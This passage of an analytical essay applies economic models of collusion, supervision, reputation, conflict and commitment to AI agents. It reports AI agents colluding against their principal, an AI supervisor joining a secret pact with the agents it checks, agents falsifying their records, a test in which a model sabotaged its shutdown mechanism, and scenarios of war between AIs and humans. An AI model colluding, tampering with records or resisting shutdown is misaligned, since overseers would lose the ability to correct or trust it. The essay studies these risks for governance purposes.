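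If the agents manage to cooperate, the owner pays out 50 hours on average instead of 30, and the agents find 0.8 faults instead of 1.6. With each fault worth 100 hours, the owner's gain falls from 130 to 30. Separate bonuses of 25 would have brought a gain of 120 without tempting the agents to cooperate. The contest is therefore better than separate bonuses only if the chance that the agents cooperate is below 10%.

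So aligning agents with each other can make them less aligned with humans, in this case their own principal. Hadfield and Koh cite work in which learning agents cooperated better once they could sign formal contracts. A and B could use such a contract to enforce their pact. The owner would do no better if the agents shared values. If each cared as much about the other's pay as its own, they would never both search carefully, because that gives them a combined 10 hours and every alternative gives them 50.

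An owner who knows that the agents can cooperate can take advantage of it. Suppose A and B can observe each other's work and hold each other to agreements, and the owner pays both of them only if both succeed. They both succeed 68% of the time if both are careful and 20% of the time if neither is. A bonus of about 21 hours is enough to get careful work from both, and the rent is about 4.2 hours each, lower than in the contest. The scheme would fail with agents that couldn't hold each other to agreements, because each would do better to take a quick look and rely on the other's careful work. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude more generally that when agents can monitor one another and cooperate, the principal should reward joint results. This helps only if the joint result is what the owner wants and the agents can't fake it.

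### Bribing the supervisor

Instead of comparing agents, the owner could appoint a supervisor. The economist Jean Tirole studied what happens if the supervisor sides with the worker. In his model, as Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, the worker knows whether conditions are easy or hard, but the owner does not. When conditions are easy, the worker could claim they are hard and work less, so the owner has to pay extra, called a rent, to get full effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and can hide it but not forge it. If the supervisor is honest, the owner can avoid paying the rent whenever the supervisor finds proof that conditions are easy.

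Suppose the rent is 10. The worker will pay up to 10 to have the proof hidden, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor 10 for each proof of easy conditions. If the supervisor finds such proof half the time, the owner can lower the fixed salary by 5, so a supervisor who doesn't mind an uncertain income costs no more than before. A supervisor who dislikes risk will want extra pay. The owner then does best to weaken the worker's incentives as well. This reduces the rent, and so the bribe the worker would offer, but it also reduces the work done.

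*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives an example in which supervision fails completely. A supervisor inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. The owner can base pay only on the report, not on true quality. If the supervisor and worker can secretly share their gains, they will always choose the report that brings them the most money, so the owner learns nothing and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

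This three-level structure matters for AI because people increasingly use one AI agent to direct and check others. Rauba and colleagues treat the supervising agent as the principal, but there is usually a human above it who relies on its reports. They propose contests among agents to improve incentives, but a pact like the one between A and B would defeat those contests. They also propose audits triggered by unusual behaviour, which would help only if the auditor did not join the pact.

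Tirole expects most secret payments to take forms other than money, and cites studies of the French tobacco monopoly in which foremen mostly sided with their workers. An AI supervisor that shared the goals of the agents it checks would need no bribe. Without shared goals, a secret deal requires each side to trust the other, which is easier if they expect to keep working together. Tirole suggests that this is why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a supervisor from a different developer, replaced often and with no private channel to the agents. But these precautions would also hinder legitimate work, because shared memory and private messages help agents work together.

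## Models of repeated dealing, reputation and courts

Expecting to meet again helps a supervisor and a worker keep a secret deal, and it can also support honest trade without a court. Suppose agents A and B, which swap a dataset for computing time, expect to keep trading indefinitely. As before, each gets 3 per round if both deliver and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent delivers until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

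### When the future outweighs the temptation

An agent that cheats gains 2 in that round, because it gets 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let δ be the value to the agent of a point in the next round, relative to a point now. The later losses are then worth 2(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain if δ is 0.5 or more. For other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from cheating an honest partner divided by the difference between the payoff in the round of cheating and the payoff in each round after trust has broken down. Here that is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. So two agents with no goal in common will deal honestly if each cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one.

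A partner with less to offer is less protected from cheating. If an AI agent gets only 1.5 a round from honest trade with a human but could still take 5 by cheating, the threshold is 3.5/4, or 0.875. The threshold approaches 1 as the gains from trading with the human disappear, which would happen in Hanson's second era.

The threat also works only if neither agent knows which round is the last. If both know that the tenth swap is the last, neither has a reason to deliver in it. Then neither has a reason to deliver in the ninth, and so on back to the first. If a user creates an agent for one job and deletes it afterwards, the agent may know which round is its last. Permanent retaliation also punishes accidents. If each agent accidentally fails to deliver in 5% of rounds, the first failure comes in about the tenth round on average, and the two would then cheat each other for ever.

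The general result is known as the folk theorem. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) states that players who are patient enough and see everything the others do can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose. In the swap, this includes nearly every achievable pair of average payoffs in which both agents get more than 1.

Repeated dealing can also sustain bad outcomes. Suppose A delivers every time while B cheats every second time, so that A averages 1.5 a round and B averages 4. A accepts this because refusing would lead both sides to cheat permanently, leaving A with only 1 a round. If δ is 0.85 or more, neither agent gains by deviating. A human in A's position would avoid conflict with an AI but still do badly. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to cheat in every round, however patient they are. Sellers can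 use the same threat of permanent retaliation to keep prices high.

The theorem therefore shows that self-interested agents can keep the peace, but not that they will, or on what terms. Wolitzky notes that it assumes all players settle on the same equilibrium, which the economists Bowles and Gintis call the problem of the "missing choreographer". Agents could settle on existing human law as the focal point, which is in effect what Hanson hopes for.

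### Dealing with strangers

Retaliation by the victim alone works poorly in a large group. If 101 agents are paired at random each round, an agent meets any particular partner about once in 100 rounds, so δ would have to be just over 0.99 to sustain cooperation. With 1,001 agents, it would have to be about 0.999. Cooperation among strangers therefore needs third parties to punish agents that cheat.

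Agents can deter cheating even without knowing who the cheat is. Kandori, in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), studied a population in which everyone delivers until somebody cheats them, and then cheats every later partner. After one agent cheats, the number of cheats roughly doubles each round, so it reaches half of a thousand agents in about ten rounds and half of a million in about twenty. The original cheat eventually meets cheats everywhere, so an agent who is patient enough will not cheat first. Ellison, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), showed that a milder version, in which cooperation can restart, needs no extraordinary patience and survives a small number of mistakes.

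This kind of cooperation breaks down if even a few agents always cheat. Suppose 1% of a million agents are faulty or malicious and cheat whatever happens. Those 10,000 agents set off the infection by themselves, and one more cheat makes no noticeable difference, so the other agents have no reason to hold back. Wolitzky reports a proof, from work with Takuo Sugaya, that in a large enough anonymous population even a tiny fixed share of such agents destroys almost all cooperation, however patient the others are. Being able to recognise partners doesn't help if agents rarely meet the same partner again. An open market for AI agents would almost certainly contain some that always cheat, so this model gives little reason to expect cooperation there.

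If partners gossip before each deal about everyone else's standing, cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions. Kandori also proved a version of the folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that change with their conduct.

The label has to contain the right information, as the swap shows. Suppose it records only whether an agent has cheated. Cheating an honest partner gains an agent 2, so a bad label deters cheating only if it lowers the agent's gains from later trade by at least 2. The way to punish a known cheat is to cheat it back, but that gains the punisher only 1 (1 instead of 0) and gives it the same bad label. No agent would give up 2 to gain 1, so nobody punishes cheats and a bad label has no effect on later trade. Wolitzky explains that with payoffs like these, the only strict equilibrium (one in which each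 player would lose by doing anything else) is for everyone always to cheat.

One remedy is a rating that also shows what the partner did, so that others can tell justified punishment from fraud. The other is to let agents refuse a deal, provided that refusing gives both sides a payoff between 1 and 3. An agent facing an honest partner won't want to refuse, so others won't mistake a refusal for an attempt to exploit someone.

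### A judge without police

Keeping track of everybody takes a lot of effort. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) argue that a judge who keeps records can make reputation work with far less information. They model the law merchant, the commercial law that they believe private judges enforced among medieval traders before states took over enforcement.

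A simplified version can be applied to the swap. Before each deal, both agents pay the judge 0.2 to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. An agent that doesn't ask can't complain later. If one cheats, the victim complains and the judge orders the cheat to pay 2.5. Nobody delivers to an agent with an unpaid judgment. Honest agents get 2.8 a round, while an agent that cheats and pays the judgment gets 2.3 in that round. Refusing to pay saves 2.5 once but cuts the agent's income from 2.8 to 1 in every later round. Any agent with δ above about 0.58 will therefore pay, so it has no reason to cheat. This threshold is only slightly above 0.5, even though no two agents need to meet twice. The judge must be honest and keep good records, but it doesn't need the power to seize anything.

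Milgrom and colleagues used the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century, as their example, but the history is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities enforced contracts there. The model's logic still holds, but the fairs are not evidence that reputation can work without a state.

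Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast developed the related idea that a court's main function is to tell people when to act together. In their model, as Wolitzky describes it, a seller deals with two buyers who can't communicate. Suppose the seller gains 3 by short-changing one buyer, and each buyer's future business is worth 2 to the seller. It would then take a boycott by both buyers to deter the seller. The buyers report to an institution that publicly rules on whether the seller cheated, and if its rulings are accurate enough, the buyers can enforce them themselves by boycotting together. However, nothing in the model would make AI traders boycott those who cheat humans.

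Specialised enforcers need a motive too. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Wolitzky, punishing an offender leaves the enforcer worse off in the short run. If everyone stopped cooperating for good after an offence, the enforcer would have no future cooperation to protect and so no reason to punish. The population does better if it resumes cooperation only after the enforcer has punished the offender. Hanson's retirees have no cooperation of their own to withhold, so they would depend on others to withhold theirs when an enforcer fails to act.

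### How AI agents differ from medieval traders

All these models assume that agents have a lasting identity, observable conduct, patience, and something to lose. AI agents differ from human traders in each respect.

AI agents can be harder to identify than human traders, who each have one body and usually one name. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who asks an assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap helper agents. Months later, the police report that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The helpers no longer exist, and the other systems all deny responsibility.

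Finding the program that acted would not be enough. Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents to identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes. A penalty deters only if it falls on whoever shares the goal behind the act. Copies of a model with the same weights (the numbers set by training) could fit either case, depending on whether each copy wants a result or wants to achieve it itself.

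Holding all copies of a model responsible for what each one does would give its developer a strong reason to prevent cheating. It would do less to restrain a copy that cares only about its own task, because that copy would bear almost none of the loss.

Agents can also easily create new identities. If the market trusts newcomers at once, an agent can cheat, register under another name and get 5 every round. The usual defence is probation, during which a newcomer earns only 1 a round. Deterring an agent with a δ of 0.9 would take two rounds of probation, and deterring one with a δ of 0.6 would take three. Honest newcomers would also earn less during probation, and if it lasted three rounds, an agent that exists for only three deals would never complete a deal outside it.

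AI agents' conduct could be easier to observe than humans', because software can log every action. Agents that read one another's source code might not need a track record. But records are reliable only if the people or programs that supply them are. eBay sellers used to answer bad ratings by giving buyers bad ratings, which discouraged honest complaints, and in 2008 the company stopped letting sellers do this. AI agents might also erase or falsify their own histories. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Harry Pei in which such tampering always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, though players with medium lifespans can sometimes sustain cooperation.

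AI agents could be patient because they do not age, but their operators can replace them at any time. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of being replaced after each round and cares about nothing that happens after it is replaced. Even if it is otherwise perfectly patient, its δ is 0.6, which is still above the 0.5 needed for the threat of retaliation to work. If it also discounts rounds it is sure to see, the threat works only if it values the next such round at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, times as much as the present one.

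If the partner faces the same 40% chance of being replaced, and its replacement arrives knowing nothing, retaliation continues only while both original agents remain. The chance that both survive a given round is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The expected later loss from cheating is then 2 × 0.36/0.64, or about 1.1, which is less than the gain of 2, so both agents cheat, however patient they are. If replacements inherit their predecessors' memories of others, the chance that retaliation continues rises back to 0.6 and honest dealing becomes possible. If an agent also cares about its successor's success, and the successor inherits its reputation, replacement no longer matters and δ returns to 1.

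Finally, many AI agents own nothing that a court could take. Deletion may not deter an agent with many copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an older OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Taking away resources is a more dependable penalty, since an agent needs computing time to pursue any goal.

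### Giving agents a lasting identity

The simplest proposal, from Hadfield's (2024) *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, is to require AI agents to register and their trading partners to check that they have. Hadfield notes that workers need identity papers and companies must register a name and address, while an AI agent can start trading without either. With registration, a person or company could be held responsible for what each agent does.

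That would give people someone to sue, but Hadfield and Koh explain that victims might still lose, because courts seldom hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. A user who tells an agent to make a million dollars may foresee very little of what it does. Legislators could write stricter rules. They could also let victims sue the agent itself, as they can sue a company, but the agent would then need to hold assets that a court could seize.

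Arbel and colleagues develop the second route in detail. Their "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, is a legal person that humans own and AIs run. It can own property, make contracts and appear in court. A public register lists its owners and the digital keys that prove its identity. The AI manager holds a master key and can issue limited ones that let, for example, one copy inspect the network settings but not change them and another spend up to $100. Whatever an AI does with a valid key counts as the A-corp's act, and each use leaves a signed record.

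A-corps would provide much of what the models need. Other traders could deal with one lasting entity, even if the programs inside it changed every hour. They could check its record, and a court could take its money. Creating a new A-corp would require registration fees and starting capital, so cheating and starting again under another name would be less attractive. In the 40% example, neither side would lose its reputation when an individual program disappeared.

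The scheme is less certain to restore patience, because that depends on what the AI in charge wants. A manager that cares only about its own achievements still has a δ of 0.6, and has reason to spend the A-corp's assets before its replacement takes over. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share important keys only with AIs that have the same goals, and expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money and disappear. But this selection happens only after the damage is done, and an emptied A-corp can't compensate anyone. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could hold them liable for more for reasons such as fraud or too little capital. The human owners could also lawfully empty the A-corp by paying its assets to themselves, so the AI may have less at stake than it appears from the register.

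Not everyone would join voluntarily, either. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials, dishonest agents can forge theirs, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to eventually require agents to register and businesses to verify them, perhaps starting with areas such as finance and health care.

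Lasting identities would help cartels as well as honest traders. Pricing agents in a cartel can more easily punish a member for cutting its prices if that member can't come back under a new name. But the signed records would also give competition authorities better evidence against cartels.

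## Models of conflict: when taking pays better than trading

A threat to stop trading deters a cheat only if the victim will still be there to carry it out. An AI agent that seizes all of a rival's computers need not fear the rival's refusal to trade. Economists long neglected this kind of behaviour. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict*, attribute this to the discipline's focus on the gains from exchange rather than on settings where nobody reliably enforces property rights.

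### What a fight costs

Suppose agents A and B both want a data centre worth 100, and no law settles who owns it. Each can spend resources on attack and defence. In the simplest contest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so if A spends 30 and B spends 10, A has a 75% chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock used formulas like this in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which people spend money to win favours rather than to produce anything. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas applied them to armed conflict.

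If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A expects to net 100*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*. One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by about 100*b*/(*a* + *b*)², so A should keep spending until that figure falls to 1. The same goes for B, so the two spend equal amounts, which means 100/(4*a*) = 1 and each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning and nets 25 on average. If they had tossed a coin for the data centre instead, each would have netted 50 on average. With *n* equal rivals, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². Ten rivals would spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each would net 1 on average.

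The waste also depends on how much extra spending improves the odds of winning. In this version, a side that outspends its rival two to one wins two-thirds of the time. If it won 80% of the time instead, two equal rivals would spend 50 each, and their combined spending would equal the value of the prize. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that a world without law can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. Otherwise it may become a hierarchy with one party on top. A balance of power among AI agents would therefore be fragile if a small lead in an area such as hacking could win everything.

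These losses are large in practice. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) reports that the world spent about 2.3% of its output on its armed forces in 2023. Economics courses give far more attention to the inefficiency from trade restrictions, typically estimated at 0.2% of output or less.

### Who gains from law

Each of the two equal rivals would pay up to 25 for a law that divided the prize evenly and ended the contest. Each of the ten rivals would pay up to 9, almost all of its share. They would do this without sympathy or a common goal, which supports Hanson's view that self-interested agents would want law. But each would prefer that the others pay, so they still have to work out how to share the cost.

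Law doesn't completely end the contest, because people also fight in court with lawyers and evidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya treat an accurate court as one where the same effort counts for more when it supports the truth. If the rightful owner's effort counts nine times as much as the challenger's, each side spends 9 instead of 25, and the owner wins 90% of the time. The owner loses this advantage if the judge starts out believing, at odds of nine to one, that the owner is in the wrong. So if humans had to defend their savings before AI judges, they would need those judges to be unbiased as well as clever.

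An advantage in fighting has the same effect. If A's effort counts nine times as much as B's, each spends 9, and A nets 81 while B nets 1. A would still welcome a law that gave it 85 and B 15, but would lose from an even split. If A's effort counts 99 times as much, each spends about 1, and A nets 98. The two could then save only about 2 by not fighting, so A would reject any law that left B with more than that.

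So a much stronger agent has little reason of its own to support law, especially law that protects large holdings by the weak. The share that A would let the weak keep shrinks as the gap in strength widens, unless A fears that other powerful agents would punish the robbery. This weakens a reply Hanson could make, that 2% of a very rich world would be plenty for humans to live on. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) raises a similar concern that human elites will lose their reason to maintain institutions that rested on mutual dependence, such as public education, once AI and robots supply their labour and soldiers.

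### Why rivals fight when both lose by it

If fighting is wasteful, rivals should be able to agree on a division that reflects their strength and avoid the cost of the fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes don't. In his example, two parties can share $100 or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This interval, called the bargaining range, exists whenever war is costly, provided the parties don't enjoy gambling and can divide the stakes finely enough.

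Fearon finds three explanations for how two rational sides could end up at war. One is that a side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that a war over the $100 would cost B $30, and a 40% chance that it would cost B only $5. A can safely demand $55, because B expects at most $45 from fighting. If A demands $80, B gives in if its cost is $30 and fights if its cost is $5. A expects $30 from war, so demanding $80 gets it 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = $60 on average. This is more than the safe $55, so A does better to demand $80 and accept a 40% risk of war.

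The tougher B could try to prevent this by telling A that B would lose little in a war. But the weaker B would say the same, so A learns nothing. To be believed, the tougher B must do something the weaker B would not, such as mobilising troops, and this can itself make war more likely.

Sometimes a party can't reveal its strength without losing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack. Explaining the plan might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but it would also have helped Russia defend against it.

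Another explanation is that some stakes are indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon considers this less convincing, because the parties could compensate the loser or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that war is itself a kind of lottery, and a destructive one, so both sides would always prefer a peaceful lottery with the same odds. The commitment problem, Fearon's remaining explanation, prevents this because somebody would have reason to break the deal.

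### A die roll in place of a war

Suppose both sides know that A would win a war for control of B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead. If it shows 1 to 9, B submits, and if it shows 10, A gives up its claim. Both have the same odds as in a war, and each saves $1 trillion.

But if the die shows 10, A can still attack, and it gains from attacking if it values control of B at more than about $1.1 trillion. If B keeps its word but A attacks after a 10, A takes over B with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so agreeing to the roll has reduced B's chance of staying independent from one in ten to one in a hundred.

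B's promise may be no better. If B values its independence at more than $10 trillion, a one-in-ten chance of keeping it is worth the cost of a war. That is still true after B loses the roll, so the roll wouldn't settle the dispute. Paying B to submit peacefully doesn't work either, because A could take the money back once it was in control. Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

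### When peace can't hold

A large advantage from striking first creates its own commitment problem. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 dispute, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $60, so each side needs at least $60 to leave the other alone, but there is only $100 to share. If the first attacker won only 65% of the time, each would need $45 and peace could hold. Repeated dealing doesn't help the gunslingers, because the victim of a successful attack can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often ruled out peace by themselves, since Europe's powers had lived at peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range, making other problems harder to solve.

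Shifts in power are a more common danger. Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of it for good and give the rest to the winner. Today each has an even chance of winning, so B can expect an average of 40 a year from fighting. Next year A's chance will rise to 90% and stay there. From then on A can expect 72 a year from fighting, so B can't expect more than 28 a year in peace. Even if A hands over the whole 100 this year, B gains more by fighting now if it looks more than six years ahead. A would promise B a larger share in later years to avoid this, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

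If A's chance were going to rise only to 70%, B could still hope for 44 a year and peace would be possible. In this example, peace between very patient rivals fails once the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. Under Powell's general condition, peace fails when the amount one side can take by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. He shows that the same mechanism explains first-strike wars and disputes over sources of power, such as high ground.

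Nobody in this example misjudges anyone's strength or intentions. As Fearon stresses, B attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. More information can therefore make war more likely, by convincing a declining party that its rival will overtake it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts these models to a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state wants to convince a rival that it won't abuse the advantage, so that the rival doesn't attack first. By Fearon's reasoning, a simple promise would not be enough, since a state that planned to abuse its power would make the same promise.

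Powell adds that even a stable balance can cost more than war if both sides have to stay armed to preserve it. If two equal rivals each earn 50 a year and spend 25 of it on defence, each keeps 25. If they fought a war that destroyed a fifth of their combined income, the winner would take the remaining 80 a year and have nobody left to guard against. Each side has an even chance of winning, so war would bring it 40 a year on average.

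These models identify conditions that make war possible, but they don't predict whether it will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### AI agents against one another

All of this applies whether or not the parties are states, and however intelligent they are. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns against assuming that intelligent agents will cooperate, because bargaining well is a separate skill and even a skilled bargainer can't make a rival's promises credible.

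AI agents could gain strength much faster than states do. An agent might double its resources overnight by renting more computers, or become far more capable when its developer releases a new model. It can also use extra computing power immediately by running more copies of itself. A rival that sees this coming is in B's position, but may have only hours to decide instead of years. But if both agents can buy the same upgrade, both improve and the balance between them may hardly change. Peace among AIs is therefore more likely if the best models and chips are available to many of them at once.

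Copying also affects how much an agent loses in a fight. An agent with backups elsewhere can survive the loss of a data centre and retaliate later, so it has less to fear from a surprise attack than a gunslinger does. But when agents lose less by fighting, the bargaining range is also narrower. Copies that all want the same result have nothing to fight over, but ten copies that each want the prize for their own task are rivals and may waste 90% of its value competing for it.

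An agent's strength may be as hard to reveal as Japan's war plan. Suppose agent A knows of a flaw in agent B's server that would let A take control of it. A can't prove this without showing B the flaw, and B would then fix it. Hammond and colleagues expect such strategic reasons for secrecy to increasingly limit what AI systems tell one another as the systems become more capable. They also think software may offer new ways to overcome the problem. For instance, agents that could read one another's code might check each other's strength and make promises they can't break. Reading code would help less if an agent's strength depended on how many computers it secretly controlled.

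With three or more agents, some can also unite against the others. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three members of an authoritarian regime who share the spoils of office. Two of them may join forces to remove the third even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards. This weakens the argument, made by both Hanson and Grace, that agents will hold back from a first robbery because they fear the next one.

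### War between AIs and humans

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AIs that have broadly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out dramatically stronger AIs because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is that much more powerful. The AIs would not need a government to go to war, since many wars are civil wars and loosely organised AIs could fight one as guerrillas. Goldstein concludes that the common obstacles to peace would be unusually severe.

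AIs and humans would find it hard to agree on who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, multiple-choice test scores are poor predictors of performance in one, and even an AI's developers can't reliably predict how it will behave in new situations. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and so see no reason to bargain with one. Two AIs would have some of these difficulties with each other, but they would be similar kinds of opponent, and copies of one model would know a great deal about each other from the start.

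Shifts in power are a bigger problem between AIs and humans. If two evenly matched AIs both become twice as capable, they remain evenly matched, but both become more powerful relative to humans. Humans can't improve themselves nearly as fast, so they would expect their relative power to decline permanently. In Powell's model, this makes humans more likely than AIs to start a war, though an AI that expected an attack might strike first. Goldstein notes that gradual change leaves more room for bargaining, but that AI may improve in sudden jumps, especially if AIs speed up their own development.

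The most obvious compromises would themselves shift power. If an AI accepts an off-switch, humans can stop it whenever it resists, even if it is resisting because they broke the rest of the deal. If humans let the AI improve itself, even within limits, it can use its new strength to demand more.

Goldstein also considers how bad a war would become once it started. He treats the choice between limited and total war as a coordination game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies can form that expectation around focal points such as coastlines, the line between soldiers and civilians, and the taboo on nuclear weapons. Such limits work best when they protect both sides. But AIs may have no civilians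 or cities of their own for humans to spare, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's backups or power supplies alone, since each has the same things to lose.

He therefore recommends that humans measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and build AIs that resemble humans enough for both sides to recognise the same limits. Slower growth has the strongest support in the models, because it addresses a problem that better information can't solve. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any conflict could stop at a border. That could make agreements easier to keep, but it would also give AIs a common homeland to organise around. The proposal is in tension with his advice to tie AIs to existing human states and give them different designs, so that they find it harder to unite.

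Goldstein would also give AIs property and contract rights to increase their trade with humans, so that both sides have more to lose from war. That protection would fade in Hanson's second era, when humans have little left to sell and would have to rely on whatever damage they could still inflict in a war.

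## Models of binding commitment: readable code and merged goals

The bargains in the war models fail when one side can't hold the other to a promise. Software agents may have a remedy that states lack, because a program can serve as a promise. If B can read the program that will decide A's action, and A can't change it afterwards, B doesn't have to rely on A's word.

### Programs that read each other

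Suppose agents A and B swap a dataset for computing time only once, with no court and no future business. As before, each gets 3 if both deliver and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. But now each agent submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that honest dealing can then be an equilibrium. The simplest program that works delivers if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise cheats.

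If both agents submit this program, the texts match, so both deliver and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program cheats, so B gets at most 1. The same is true for A, so neither gains by switching. Retaliation doesn't require a second round because A's program responds to B's program rather than B's past conduct.

Tennenholtz also proved a one-shot version of the folk theorem, in which programs of this kind take the place of repeated dealing. It has the same drawback, since the programs can sustain mutual cheating and unfair deals, such as the one that gives A 1.5 and B 4.

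Comparing texts is also fragile. If two honest programmers write the same rule in slightly different words, their programs will cheat each other.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used mathematical proof instead of comparing the programs' texts. Their programs can cooperate with partners whose code differs from their own, and never cooperate with a partner that defects. But the analysis assumed the programs had unlimited computing time. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

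Of these programs, the strict one delivers only if it finds a proof that its partner will deliver to it, while the lenient one delivers unless it finds a proof that its partner will cheat it. The limit on proof length can change what the lenient program does. Against a program that always cheats, a lenient program with a limit of 10 characters delivers because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and cheats.

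If the length limit is high enough, two copies of the strict program both deliver. By the same reasoning, two copies of the lenient program both cheat. The first result is counterintuitive because each strict copy has to prove that the other will deliver, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the program would cheat.

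Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, explains this. Loosely, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement outright. Here, the statement is that both strict copies deliver. If a short enough proof of it exists, both copies will find the proof and deliver, making the statement true. Anyone can verify this from the code, so the theorem applies. Critch had earlier extended the theorem to proofs of limited length, which guarantees that the copies' search will succeed.

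The proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be the sentence "If the programs can prove this sentence, both will deliver."
2. Suppose the programs can prove S. They can also prove that they have done so, and together these facts prove that both will deliver.
3. Once the programs have proved that both will deliver, both do deliver. So if they can prove S, both deliver, which is exactly what S states. S is therefore true.
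4. These steps are themselves a proof of S. The programs can find it, so both deliver.

For the lenient program, the same steps work with "cheat" in place of "deliver", and the prediction of conflict fulfils itself.

The lenient program never cheats a partner that would have delivered, but it does worse against its own copy, and worse still against the strict program. Critch and colleagues left that last pairing as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, for a proof system they designed. Exchanging the words "deliver" and "cheat" throughout turns each program into the other, and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must act differently. The strict one never delivers to a partner that cheats, so it must be the one that cheats, and it gets 5 while the lenient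 one gets 0.

The strict program also rewards partners for being easy to understand, because it cheats any partner whose code is too tangled to check, even one that would have delivered. Critch and colleagues see a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. If they open their books to each other, each may become convinced that the other is about to betray it. They should therefore adopt the strict rule first, so that better information leads to cooperation.

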